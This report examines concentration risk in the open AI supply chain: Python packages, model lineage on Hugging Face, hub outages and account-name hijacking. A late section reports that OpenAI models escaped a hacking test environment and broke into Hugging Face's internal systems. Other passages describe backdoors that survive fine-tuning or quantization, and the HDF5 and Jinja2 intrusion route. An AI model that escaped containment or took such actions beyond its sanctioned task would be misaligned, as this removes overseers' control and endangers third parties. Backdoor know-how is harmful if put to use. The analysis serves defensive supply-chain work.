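The biggest gap in the public data is at the largest AI companies, which don't publish full lists of the software that serves their models and can afford to write their own replacements for open packages. The data can show how concentrated the open ecosystem is, but not whether one bad package would affect most chatbot users.

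### Who maintains these packages

The big frameworks have far more people working on them than xz-utils did. Meta created PyTorch and handed it to a foundation in 2022, though Meta's engineers still do much of the work. Hugging Face's staff lead the development of Transformers. NumPy is a community project that accepts donations through a non-profit organisation.

Ecosyste.ms listed 4,290 people who had contributed code to what appears to be PyTorch's main repository, compared with 2,809 for Transformers and 1,838 for NumPy. Its scores imply that the most active contributor made about 3% of all code changes in PyTorch, 6% in Transformers and 8% in NumPy. By this measure, none of the three appears to depend on one person as xz-utils did in 2022, and each would probably carry on if its most active contributor left.

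The contributor counts make the teams look larger than they are because they include people who fixed one spelling mistake ten years ago. They also don't show how many people can approve changes or publish a release. A large team can survive a resignation more easily, but each extra person with publishing rights adds an account that an attacker could steal.

Transformers requires PyYAML, which reads YAML configuration files. Pandas requires python-dateutil, which handles dates and in turn requires six, a package that helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3. PyYAML, python-dateutil and six were all near the top of Tsakpinis and colleagues' February 2026 ranking of PyPI packages by how much impact better maintenance would have. *showing our work* (2026), a blog post about the ranking, points out that all three had a maintenance score of zero. The packages idna, colorama and zipp also scored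 zero.

A zero reflects only the previous 90 days, so it doesn't prove that the package is abandoned. Python 2 has been out of support since 2020, so the six package may be finished. A high score can also mislead. The post notes that automated accounts can keep a project looking active when no human is reading it. An activity score can't show whether someone would respond to a serious flaw, which matters more.

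Machine learning software depends on some of the same basic packages, such as PyYAML and six, as web applications and office scripts, so Tsakpinis and colleagues' figures for PyPI as a whole are relevant here. By their rough count, 42.6% of the 730 highest-impact packages have a single maintainer. Only 33.6% had a link for donations, although 96.6% had contact details.

A package without a donation link may still have funding, since a company may pay its maintainers. But the support programmes that Tsakpinis and colleagues examined covered the critical packages poorly. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers out of its customers' subscriptions, fully supported 277 PyPI packages. Under the researchers' model, these accounted for 22.66% of the possible gain from better maintenance, compared with 80.01% for the 730 critical packages. GitHub Sponsors, which lets users donate to developers,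 supported the owners of 20,433 packages, but these accounted for only 27.89% of the possible gain. Even this figure is generous, because a single donation of any size counted as support.

### Which of the four conditions they meet

PyTorch, NumPy and the small packages that popular libraries depend on clearly meet the condition on reach. They also meet the condition on privilege, because Python gives an imported package the same rights as the program that imports it. Malicious code in PyYAML could therefore read the same files and keys as malicious code in PyTorch. The big libraries also do the arithmetic, so an error in them could change a model's answers.

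Whether a faulty release reaches a project automatically depends partly on the project's version requirements. Across the 51 agent frameworks in *ADK Arena*, 35.0% of these requirements pinned an exact version and 25.5% set no limit. Ecosyste.ms lists recent PyTorch upgrades proposed by Dependabot, a GitHub tool, including one from version 2.3.0 to 2.10.0 and another from 2.4.0 to 2.11.0. Those projects had skipped several releases, and a malicious release among those would not have reached the projects. The list can't show how common this is, because projects with open version ranges don't need such proposals. Small packages may spread faults faster than large ones, since a developer who pins PyTorch can easily forget to pin its dependencies.

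Whether a failed package has a substitute depends on how it failed. If the owner of a small package deleted it, another programmer could probably write a replacement quickly, but thousands of projects would then have to switch, as with left-pad. A malicious release is easier to deal with once someone finds it, because users can return to the previous version.

Replacing PyTorch itself would take much longer. Gao and colleagues found 201 packages that had dropped PyTorch and everything built on it. Developers gave a reason for 44 of these. In 13 cases they wanted a smaller installation, and some of those packages moved to ONNX, a format for running finished models without the original framework. Each of these changes took programming work, so thousands of projects could not make them quickly.

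PyTorch is unlikely to disappear suddenly, because it has an open licence and many copies exist. A silent error in its arithmetic is more plausible. Users could go back to an older version within minutes, but only after somebody noticed the results were wrong.

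## How many models descend from a few base models

A flaw in a model's weights is harder to fix than a faulty PyTorch release, because other developers may already have built new models from those weights. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with someone else's, called the base model. The models they make from it are called its derivatives.

### How one model comes to depend on another

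Developers most often make a derivative by fine-tuning. They continue training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers, and save a complete new set of weights. Most of the weights change only slightly.

An adapter adds a small correction to the base model's weights without changing the originals. The most common kind, LoRA, uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, for a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The developer can publish B and A without W, so anyone using the adapter also needs the base model.

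Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and usually works best when the models descend from the same base.

A model can also depend on another without containing any of its weights. Developers often use an existing model to write training examples, to choose which web pages to train on, or to score a new model's answers. Each of these uses influences the new model's weights, but comparing the two models' weights would reveal little or nothing about that influence.

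### Rebuilding the family trees

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent in a metadata tag, such as one beginning with `base_model:finetune:`. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to map which models descend from which in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One example is Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had derivatives, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. A flaw introduced in either one could therefore have spread to many models without being in IBM's.

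Merged models have more than one parent, so a diagram of model descent is a network rather than a tree. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent, leaving many gaps in the diagram.

Researchers can recover some missing links from the models' weights, because fine-tuning changes them so little. Horwitz's team measures the distance between two models by summing the squared differences between corresponding weights. Distance alone doesn't reveal which model is the parent, and two fine-tuned versions of one base can be closer to each other than to the base, so the method also uses upload dates. Among more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent appeared on the hub before the derivative in 99.73% of cases. Quantized copies can also cause confusion, because they are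 almost as close to every other model as the original is. The method assumes that quantized copies have no derivatives, which was true of 99.41% of them.

These regularities come from people who documented their models, and other uploaders may behave differently. Deletions are also a problem, since 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified had disappeared from the hub. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a newer method that assumes no intermediate model is missing, so the method would need changes before it could work on Hugging Face as a whole.

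Language models tend to be further removed from their base models than computer-vision models are. More than 96% of the computer-vision models in the atlas were derived directly from a base model, compared with 55% of language models, and over 5% of language models were at least five steps away from one. The user of a language model may therefore depend on several intermediate developers.

### What the 90% figure measures

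In LLMSCBench, a dataset of public Hugging Face applications and their components, Ma and colleagues found 161 base models with more than 100 descendants each. Together these accounted for 98,436 of the dataset's 109,211 models, or 90.1%.

This figure is hard to interpret because the collection method was bound to make large families dominate the dataset. It started with 2,975 models that applications already used, then added another 106,236 by following fine-tuning links in both directions. If an application used one member of a family of 5,000, the whole family could be included, while a standalone model that no application used could not.

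The 98,436 descendants are only about 5% of the 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot. The true share of the hub that descends from those 161 models could be well above 5%, since most uploaders don't name a parent, but nothing in the LLMSCBench data implies that it is near 90%. The cutoff also matters, because anyone who selects the largest families will find that they contain most of the models. The small number of families needed to reach that majority is more informative. They average about 611 descendants each.

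Direct use seems much less concentrated. The most-used model, an image generator from Black Forest Labs called FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64 of the 2,008 applications that listed their models, or about 3%. Of the 2,975 models in use, 2,059 appeared in only one application.

This count, by contrast, understates how many applications depend on a base model, because an application that uses a fine-tuned version of FLUX.1-dev counts only towards that version. Fine-tuned derivatives made up 42.8% of the models that applications used directly. A better measure would be the share of applications whose model descends from a given base, through any number of steps. I expect this share to be well above 3% but well below 90% for each of the most popular bases.

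### What people download

Download records cover more of the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day. For most rankings, it ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

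*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 prominent language models until March 2026. It uses counts of downloads and derivatives, along with data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models.

| What the researchers counted | Leader | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of one model, August 2024 to August 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% | Longpre and colleagues |
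| Downloads from one account, same period | lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| New derivatives of tracked models, February 2026 | Qwen family | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens of open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31.1% | Lambert and Brand |

No single model dominates downloads. The shares of the ten most downloaded models imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index below 0.01, equivalent to more than 100 equally popular models. Downloads are much more concentrated by account and by model family.

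The leading account, lmstudio-community, mostly repackages other developers' models, for example by quantizing them to run on ordinary computers. Together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it supplied over 22% of recent downloads, while DeepSeek's own account supplied 9.6%. An attacker might therefore reach more new users by stealing a repackager's password than by stealing DeepSeek's.

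Before late 2022, the top 100 developers received more than 90% of model downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone received 40–60%. Hobbyists and online communities then took a growing share, especially after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's Llama had 11%. But Qwen includes many models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. A flaw in one model would not affect all the derivatives unless it came from something the whole family shares, such as training data. The 69% excludes models with five downloads or fewer and copies repackaged for local use.

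### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Some downloads involve no user. For example, the automated tests for the inference engine vLLM repeatedly fetch OPT-125M, a small model from 2022. Conversely, a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from an internal copy. Cloud providers also keep copies, and some users get their models from other hubs, such as ModelScope in China.

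Small models also attract a disproportionate number of downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights or fewer had 32.9 million downloads between them, about as many as all the models of six competing developers.

Developers can rank differently by downloads than by usage on OpenRouter. Qwen had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Llama, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi processed the most text on OpenRouter that January. The OpenRouter data includes only the ten most-used open models each month, so it undercounts families like Qwen, whose users are spread over dozens of models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because OpenRouter has a limited selection of models and users. Lambert and Brand argue that the different measures are strongly correlated. This seems right for countries, since Chinese models lead in both downloads and OpenRouter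 usage, but less so for individual developers.

Direct download counts also leave out a base model's influence through its derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models with derivatives, the descendants' downloads exceeded the model's own. They propose adding the two counts. A base with 1,000 downloads and two derivatives with 5,000 each would score 11,000. This total is closer to package reach, but a merged model counts towards each of its parents, so adding the scores of different bases can count the same download several times.

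### Models and data that the tags leave out

Family trees built from hub tags mostly record which model's weights a developer started with. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that looks for the other models and datasets a model depends on. It uses an AI agent to read a released model's papers, documentation and code, list the models and datasets behind it, and repeat the process for each of those. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI documented unusually thoroughly, ModSleuth found 409 upstream models and datasets, some of them eight steps away.

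ModSleuth studied three other releases, and the checks confirmed 1,654 links in total. Only 28 of these involved one model's weights coming from another's, so a conventional family tree would omit nearly all of them. Another 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, mostly with other models.

Of the 481 confirmed links in the Olmo 3 graph, 209 concern evaluation or borrowed methods, which influenced the developers' decisions without entering the training data. The 409 is therefore not a count of things that could corrupt Olmo 3. Anthropic's Claude models did both the extraction and most of the checking, so the two steps may share some errors. Many real dependencies are probably missing, because ModSleuth can find only what developers have disclosed.

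Some disclosed dependencies are still hard to find. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, describes training data from OpenAI's models. The appendix mentions more data from a tool called ScholarQA, and ScholarQA's code uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. A reader would have to check all three places to learn that DR Tulu probably depends on Claude.

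In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 items. They distinguished 13 types of dependency, from fine-tuning to using one model to judge another. Their map of the Olmo 3 family has 681 items, while the one for GPT-4 has 38. The size of a map depends heavily on the developer's openness. GPT-4 surely needed at least as many ingredients as Olmo 3, but OpenAI disclosed less about them.

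One chain in the Olmo 3 map leads back to Llama, even though the Allen Institute tried to avoid training on text from Llama because of the restrictions in Meta's licence, and removed Llama's answers from one dataset. Olmo 3's training also used prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3. Some of those came from another dataset, Big-Math, where they had been rewritten using Llama 3.1. If such a careful team could not keep Llama out, most developers probably don't know which models have influenced theirs.

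The hidden dependencies are concentrated too. Adhikesaven and colleagues found Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 70 times, DeepSeek-R1 43 times and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 36 times among the links in which one model generated, filtered, rewrote or judged data for another. All but one of the 15 families that Hong and colleagues mapped depended on at least one closed model, and OpenAI was the most common upstream organisation.

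### What a derivative inherits

A base model's errors can reach a later model through text alone. An early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained the new model on Claude 3 output collected from the web. Hong and colleagues found this case in Anthropic's report.

Models can inherit deliberate flaws through the weights of their base model. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Fine-tuning weakens simple backdoors, but Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed one called P-Trojan to last through several rounds.

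Whether a user's training weakens or strengthens a backdoor depends on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a model's error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If g is the gradient for the user's task and b is the gradient for the backdoor, a training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg and the backdoor's error by about −η(g · b). The backdoor's error therefore rises and the backdoor fades when g and b point in opposite directions, but when they point in similar directions, its error falls and the user's harmless training strengthens it.

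In P-Trojan, the attacker aligns the two gradients in advance for the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The attacker can't know exactly what each user will train on, so the method presumably works best when users' tasks resemble the ones the attacker prepared for. The experiments used Qwen and Llama models, the two families with the most derivatives.

Quantization doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors worked more than 90% of the time in every quantized format tested. The detector Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in both full-precision models but missed it after 8-bit quantization. Four other detection and removal methods failed even on the full-precision models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until someone quantizes the model,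 so a clean test of the original doesn't show that the quantized copy is safe. Many people run quantized copies from accounts like lmstudio-community.

Attackers can also use an open base model's weights to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then try the same inputs on a company's private derivative. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adapted models had the same security vulnerabilities as their parents. How often an attack carries over probably depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

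### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also inherit traits through subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers prompt or train one copy of a model, the teacher, to prefer cats. The teacher then generates sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything unsuitable. They fine-tune another copy, the student, on those numbers and ask for its favourite animal. The student picks cats more often than it did before, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

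A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's traits, even when someone reading the training data would see nothing wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and found that it worked only if teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work. The effect depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student largely removes it. Other experiments have passed on backdoors in the same way.

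Researchers disagree about whether two models must share a base for a preference to pass from one to the other through training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on numbers generated by each other and found no transfer in either direction. For example, OLMo chose cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats, compared with 1.5% before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. These included pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, and pairs of Pythia models of different sizes, which cannot have started from the same weights.

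The results may differ because the models in the 30 pairs had compatible tokenizers. The training methods also differed. A shared base still seems to help, but a developer can't assume that a different base gives complete protection.

Qwen's popularity makes this more relevant. Developers often use Qwen models both as bases and to generate or filter training data, so the teacher and student will often belong to the same family. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals or colours, and the students train on data from a single teacher. Real training sets mix many sources, which probably dilutes the effect.

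### Copies without repairs

Removing a base model does less damage than the removal of left-pad did, because fine-tuned, merged and quantized derivatives each contain a complete set of weights. The base model itself may also survive in copies. When Horwitz and colleagues built their atlas, 3,038 references on Hugging Face pointed to a page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that no longer existed, but two re-uploaded copies accounted for 3.5% of downloads in the latest year of Longpre and colleagues' figures.

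Adapters are the exception because they need the base model each time someone loads them, much as a package needs its dependencies. FLUX.1-dev had more direct derivatives than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, and most derivatives of FLUX are adapters. If FLUX.1-dev disappeared, people using those adapters would have to find a copy of exactly the same weights.

If a developer publishes repaired weights for a flawed base model, existing derivatives that run independently of the base stay as they were, whereas projects with open version ranges receive a package's fixes automatically. Quantizing the repaired model takes little computing time. Fine-tuning it again requires the original training data, more computing time and a new round of tests, and many of the people who uploaded derivatives may have lost interest. An old adapter may load on the repaired base, but it was trained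 for the old weights and may no longer work well.

The base model's developer can't easily warn the people affected, because most models on the hub have no parent model listed. After the xz backdoor, users could return to a clean earlier version, but a derivative of a backdoored model may not have one.

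## What happens when a model hub fails, loses a model or is broken into

Base models and their derivatives mostly reach users through Hugging Face. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues searched public code on GitHub in February 2026 and found 169,314 applications that load models from the hub (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). The count leaves out all private code, and many of the applications are probably student projects or abandoned demonstrations, but every one relies on Hugging Face to be reachable and to return the model its developer intended.

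### From a name to a file on disk

Nomic AI publishes a model for searching program code as `nomic-ai/CodeRankEmbed`, where `nomic-ai` is the account and `CodeRankEmbed` is the model's name within it. A program that loads the model often identifies it only by this full name, and Hugging Face's software finds and loads the files.

Each model on the hub is a Git repository, a folder with a recorded history. Whenever someone changes the files, Git saves a snapshot of the whole folder, called a commit. The `main` branch is a label on the newest commit, so it moves each time the owner uploads a change. Unless the program specifies a commit, the loading code first queries the hub for the commit that `main` points to.

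The loading code receives a 40-character commit identifier. Git computes it from the files and their history, so changing a file produces a different identifier. The code then requests each file by account, model, commit and file name. For example, it might request `config.json` from CodeRankEmbed at the commit beginning `3c4b6080`.

Model weights can fill many gigabytes, so the hub keeps large files in separate storage and delivers them through servers in several regions. For each large file, the repository holds only a small pointer, which includes the file's SHA-256 hash. The commit identifier depends on this pointer, so changing the weights also changes the identifier.

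The loading code saves what it downloads in a local cache, a folder on the user's machine. The next time the program starts, the code checks which commit `main` points to and downloads only the files that have changed. If the hub doesn't respond, the code can fall back on the cached copy. If the program specifies an exact commit that is already in the cache, the code doesn't need to contact the hub.

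What a reference leads to can change at several points along this path:

| Part of the reference | Example | Who can change what it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `nomic-ai` | Its owner, or whoever registers the name after the owner deletes the account |
| Model name | `CodeRankEmbed` | The account's owner, by deleting, replacing or transferring the model |
| Branch | `main` | Anyone who can upload to the repository |
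| Commit | `3c4b6080…` | Nobody, provided the user checks the files against it |

The condition in the last row matters if someone breaks into the hub, because a compromised server could send altered weights even when a user requests the right commit. A user who had recorded the file's hash earlier could detect the change by comparing it with the hash of the download.

### When the hub is down

The best-documented outage began on 22 April 2024. According to Hugging Face's *2024-04-22 - Hub Incident Post Mortem* (2024), the hub stopped responding at 9:30 and was not fully back until 15:51, Central European time. It went down again for 49 minutes the next evening and for 18 minutes the morning after that. In total, the hub was unusable or nearly so for about seven and a half hours.

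Ordinary requests had overloaded the database. Programs can request the contents of a model's `main` branch, and before the second crash many were doing so for `sentence-transformers/all-mpnet-base-v2`, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for searching. The hub's reply also listed more than 300 Spaces (applications hosted on the hub) that used the model, and collecting their details took a lot of work. The model's popularity therefore increased both the number of requests and the work each one required. The engineers blamed a similar request about a dataset for the first crash, but they had trouble reproducing it because colleagues had already fixed much of the problem.

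Users who gave up on a slow page and refreshed it then added to the load, because the hub kept processing the abandoned request as well as the new one. If 50,000 people open a page that needs ten database requests, and each loads it three times instead of once, the database has to handle a million extra requests.

The engineers took two to three days to find the cause. On the first morning they blocked traffic from a Java program, which eased the load but did not solve the problem. They confirmed their explanation by sending the suspect request from 512 simulated users at once, which made the site slow down or stop responding. Before the repair, then, an attacker could probably have taken the hub offline with a script of about ten lines. Hugging Face has since added time limits and rewritten the slow database queries.

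Most later outages on record were much shorter. IsDown's *Hugging Face Status. Is Hugging Face Down?* lists at least six between 18 and 26 June 2025, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes. IsDown's *Outage in Hugging Face* (2025) reports a longer one on 20 October 2025, which degraded some services for about three hours. Amazon Web Services had a major failure the same day, which may have been the cause.

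Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*, which draws on Hugging Face's status page, gives 98.89% uptime over 90 days. That would mean about 24 hours of downtime, but Pingoru tracks 13 services, so someone who only wanted to download a model probably lost less time.

During a hub outage, a machine that starts without a copy of its model's weights can't download them, but a chatbot that is already running keeps working because its weights are in memory. One user told IsDown that a container could not download its models because it could not connect to the hub. A company that adds servers at busy times could have the same trouble if each new server fetches its weights from Hugging Face. Its existing servers would then have to handle all the traffic.

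Parts of the hub can also fail separately. In *Repository-specific HTTP 503 when downloading nomic-ai/CodeRankEmbed*, a user reports being unable to download any file from that repository, although the hub still returned the full list of files and other models downloaded normally. The user had pinned an exact commit, which fixes the version of the files but doesn't ensure that the hub can deliver them. In another thread, *"Access Denied" trying to download any model*, people could not download even models they had fetched a few weeks earlier. IsDown once relayed a notice from Hugging Face that some downloads were failing only in Singapore. A status page can therefore show a working website while some users can't download model weights.

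### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The nearest parallel to left-pad is the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The AI company Runway hosted it on Hugging Face as `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, where it had 11,100 likes, and took the page down in August 2024.

Runway's reason is unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material, but presents the link to the removal only as a question in its headline. The page could also have disappeared earlier, when Hugging Face said it might disable the repository in a dispute between Runway and Stability AI over the rights to the model, recorded in *Report: Legal issue(s)*. Whether a model's page stays up can therefore depend on the hub and on other companies' legal claims as well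 as on the uploader.

The removal broke some programs that already had all the weights they needed. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, can load a model from a single file. Such a file may lack the settings that describe how the model's parts fit together, so Diffusers identified the model's family and fetched the settings from a reference repository. For models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this was Runway's. Nair, a Diffusers developer, warned users that this automatic method would no longer work unless they had Runway's repository in their cache. Someone who had fine-tuned the model and kept all the weights could still get an error because a few small files were missing.

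People uploaded replacements, as they did for left-pad. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is one archival copy, and the account `stable-diffusion-v1-5` offers the same content. According to PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a third copy, from Comfy-Org, includes a file with the same hash as the original. Users who know the original hash can verify that file without trusting Comfy-Org. They can't verify Comfy-Org's smaller, half-precision version this way, because converting the weights changes the hash.

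npm restored left-pad under its original name and version, so broken projects recovered without any changes. Nobody did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each project had to switch to a new name, and news of the removal travelled informally. One user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a warning on the page of a model that depended on it. Another, aki0327, saw the error and took it for a licensing problem, then asked Hugging Face to reset their licence status. A reply explained that the repository no longer existed and suggested a copy.

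The change usually took one line of code, and the model's licence allowed redistribution. For most users, the removal was probably a nuisance only until they found out what had happened.

### Caches, mirrors and other hubs

A local cache is the simplest protection, but it holds only what that machine has already downloaded. Containers often start with an empty cache unless the developer has built the weights into the image or attached permanent storage. Larger organisations can run a shared cache that fetches each file from the hub once and then serves it internally. During an outage, the shared cache can still supply models that someone in the organisation has already used, but no others.

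Mirrors copy files from the hub in advance. Hugging Face's download software has a setting for the server's address, so users can switch to a mirror without rewriting their programs. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, is more independent than a mirror because it has its own accounts and storage. Many developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, publish there directly. The inference engine vLLM can download from ModelScope if the user changes a setting. But the same name on two hubs may belong to different publishers, so a careful user would compare the files' hashes before switching.

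Copies make it harder to withdraw a model when there is a good reason to do so. If Runway did remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of abuse material, the archives that helped legitimate users also undid much of the removal. left-pad didn't raise this problem because nobody had a reason to want it gone. A mirror that automatically copies every change will also copy malicious ones.

Some apparent alternatives also depend on Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, list many models from the hub. When a customer chose one of these models, the platform could fetch it from Hugging Face by name, which an attacker could exploit.

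### When an account name changes hands

In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls model namespace reuse. When someone deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available again. An attacker could register the name and create a model with the old model's name, which programs that still referred to the old model could then download.

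Unit 42 distinguishes two ways an attacker can replace a model by registering a deleted account's name. In the first, the owner deletes the account, its models disappear, and programs that need them get an error. This gives users a chance to notice before an attacker takes the name. The second is harder to notice because the owner transfers the model to another account first. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and users have no reason to update their code. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

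Unit 42 gives the invented example of DentalAI, a company whose model detects cavities. A larger firm buys the company, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. The clinics' software keeps using the old name without interruption, even when it one day downloads an attacker's model under that name.

The researchers tested the attack on both cloud platforms, Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry, and it worked on each. They looked for models that the platforms still offered although the author's account no longer existed, then registered one of the abandoned names for each platform. Some model formats can run code as they load, and the researchers' replacement models contained code that connected back to their own servers when the platform deployed the models.

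On Vertex AI, the researchers gained access to a dedicated container with limited scope, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model. An attacker with the same access could have interfered with the deployed model and looked for a way into Google's or Microsoft's wider systems, which the researchers had not breached.

Kaggle, Google's site for data science, also offered several models whose names an attacker could have taken. Unit 42 found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub, some of them well known. Such names are easy to overlook because they also appear in default settings, comments and example notebooks.

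After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models, and it now blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This protects Google's customers but not someone who loads a model by the same name directly from Hugging Face. npm's placeholders for removed packages seem a better remedy, because they protect everyone who uses the name.

The number of exposed models is uncertain. Many of the parent models in Horwitz and colleagues' atlas are missing from the hub, but a missing model is open to this attack only if the account that hosted it is also gone. An attacker can't take over `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, for example, as long as Runway keeps its account.

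Pinning a model to a specific commit stops the usual form of this attack. The attacker's repository has different contents and therefore different commit identifiers, so a request for the old commit returns an error instead of a malicious model. Unit 42 also recommends scanning important models and then keeping private copies of them.

### The intrusion of July 2026

Taking over an abandoned name gives an attacker control of one account's models, but someone who breaks into the hub itself might reach every model on it. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, and a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the longer account's main findings in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

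The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically, as they do other datasets that users upload. The dataset exploited two weaknesses. The first involved HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers that lets a dataset refer to data kept in another file. The intruder used this feature to make the server return its own local files, which revealed secret keys and the source code of the processing software. The second involved Jinja2, the template package that PyTorch also installs. The intruder put a template in the dataset's configuration, and the server ran the code inside it.

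From that server the intruder took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and moved into several internal clusters. It also reached the system that manages the company's source code. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry to Saturday 11 July and notes that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The intruder was inside for about two and a half days.

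OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models had escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, which OpenAI used to keep a local cache of public packages. A cache that protects a company from outages can also give attackers a new way in.

Hugging Face closed both entry points, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a course on attacking AI systems, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The intruder had left pieces of benchmark code on the machines that nobody could tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an attacker's presence), so rebuilding was safer than trying to prove that each machine was clean.

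The damage appears to have been small. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. By 27 July it had concluded that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The intruder had also read some records of search queries.

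This is good evidence that the intruder did not alter public models, but much weaker evidence that the intruder could not have done so. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent had administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could change Hugging Face's private source code. Someone who can change that code may be able to change what the hub sends to users, unless a reviewer or an automated check stops the change. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. An attacker with a stolen token that has upload rights could publish a new version of a model that would look like the owner's work.

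The intruder's goal probably explains the lack of tampering better than any barrier does. OpenAI says its models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the benchmark, and altering someone else's chatbot would not have helped them do that. A criminal or a government with the same access might have had a reason to tamper.

If an intruder replaced the weights of a popular model, anyone with an older copy could detect the change by comparing hashes, but a rarely used model may have no copy outside the hub. Comparing stored files would also miss an attack in which a compromised server sent altered weights to a few chosen users and the correct ones to everyone else. Only hash checks by those users, or the server's logs, would reveal it.

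### Does the hub meet the four conditions?

For availability, Hugging Face clearly meets the condition on reach, and an outage immediately affects every machine that needs a file it doesn't already have. The hub's influence is also strong in this sense, since a program can't run a model without its weights. Hugging Face meets the condition on substitutes less clearly, because users can keep their own copies. In April 2024 the hub was a single point of failure for new installations without a copy, much as npm was during the left-pad incident, but a company with its own copies might not have noticed the outage.

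A permanent closure would be more serious. Popular models would survive on other hubs and on thousands of private machines, but many obscure fine-tuned models and adapters would probably be lost. Much of the metadata that links derivatives to their base models would probably be lost too, which would make it harder to tell users that a model has a flaw.

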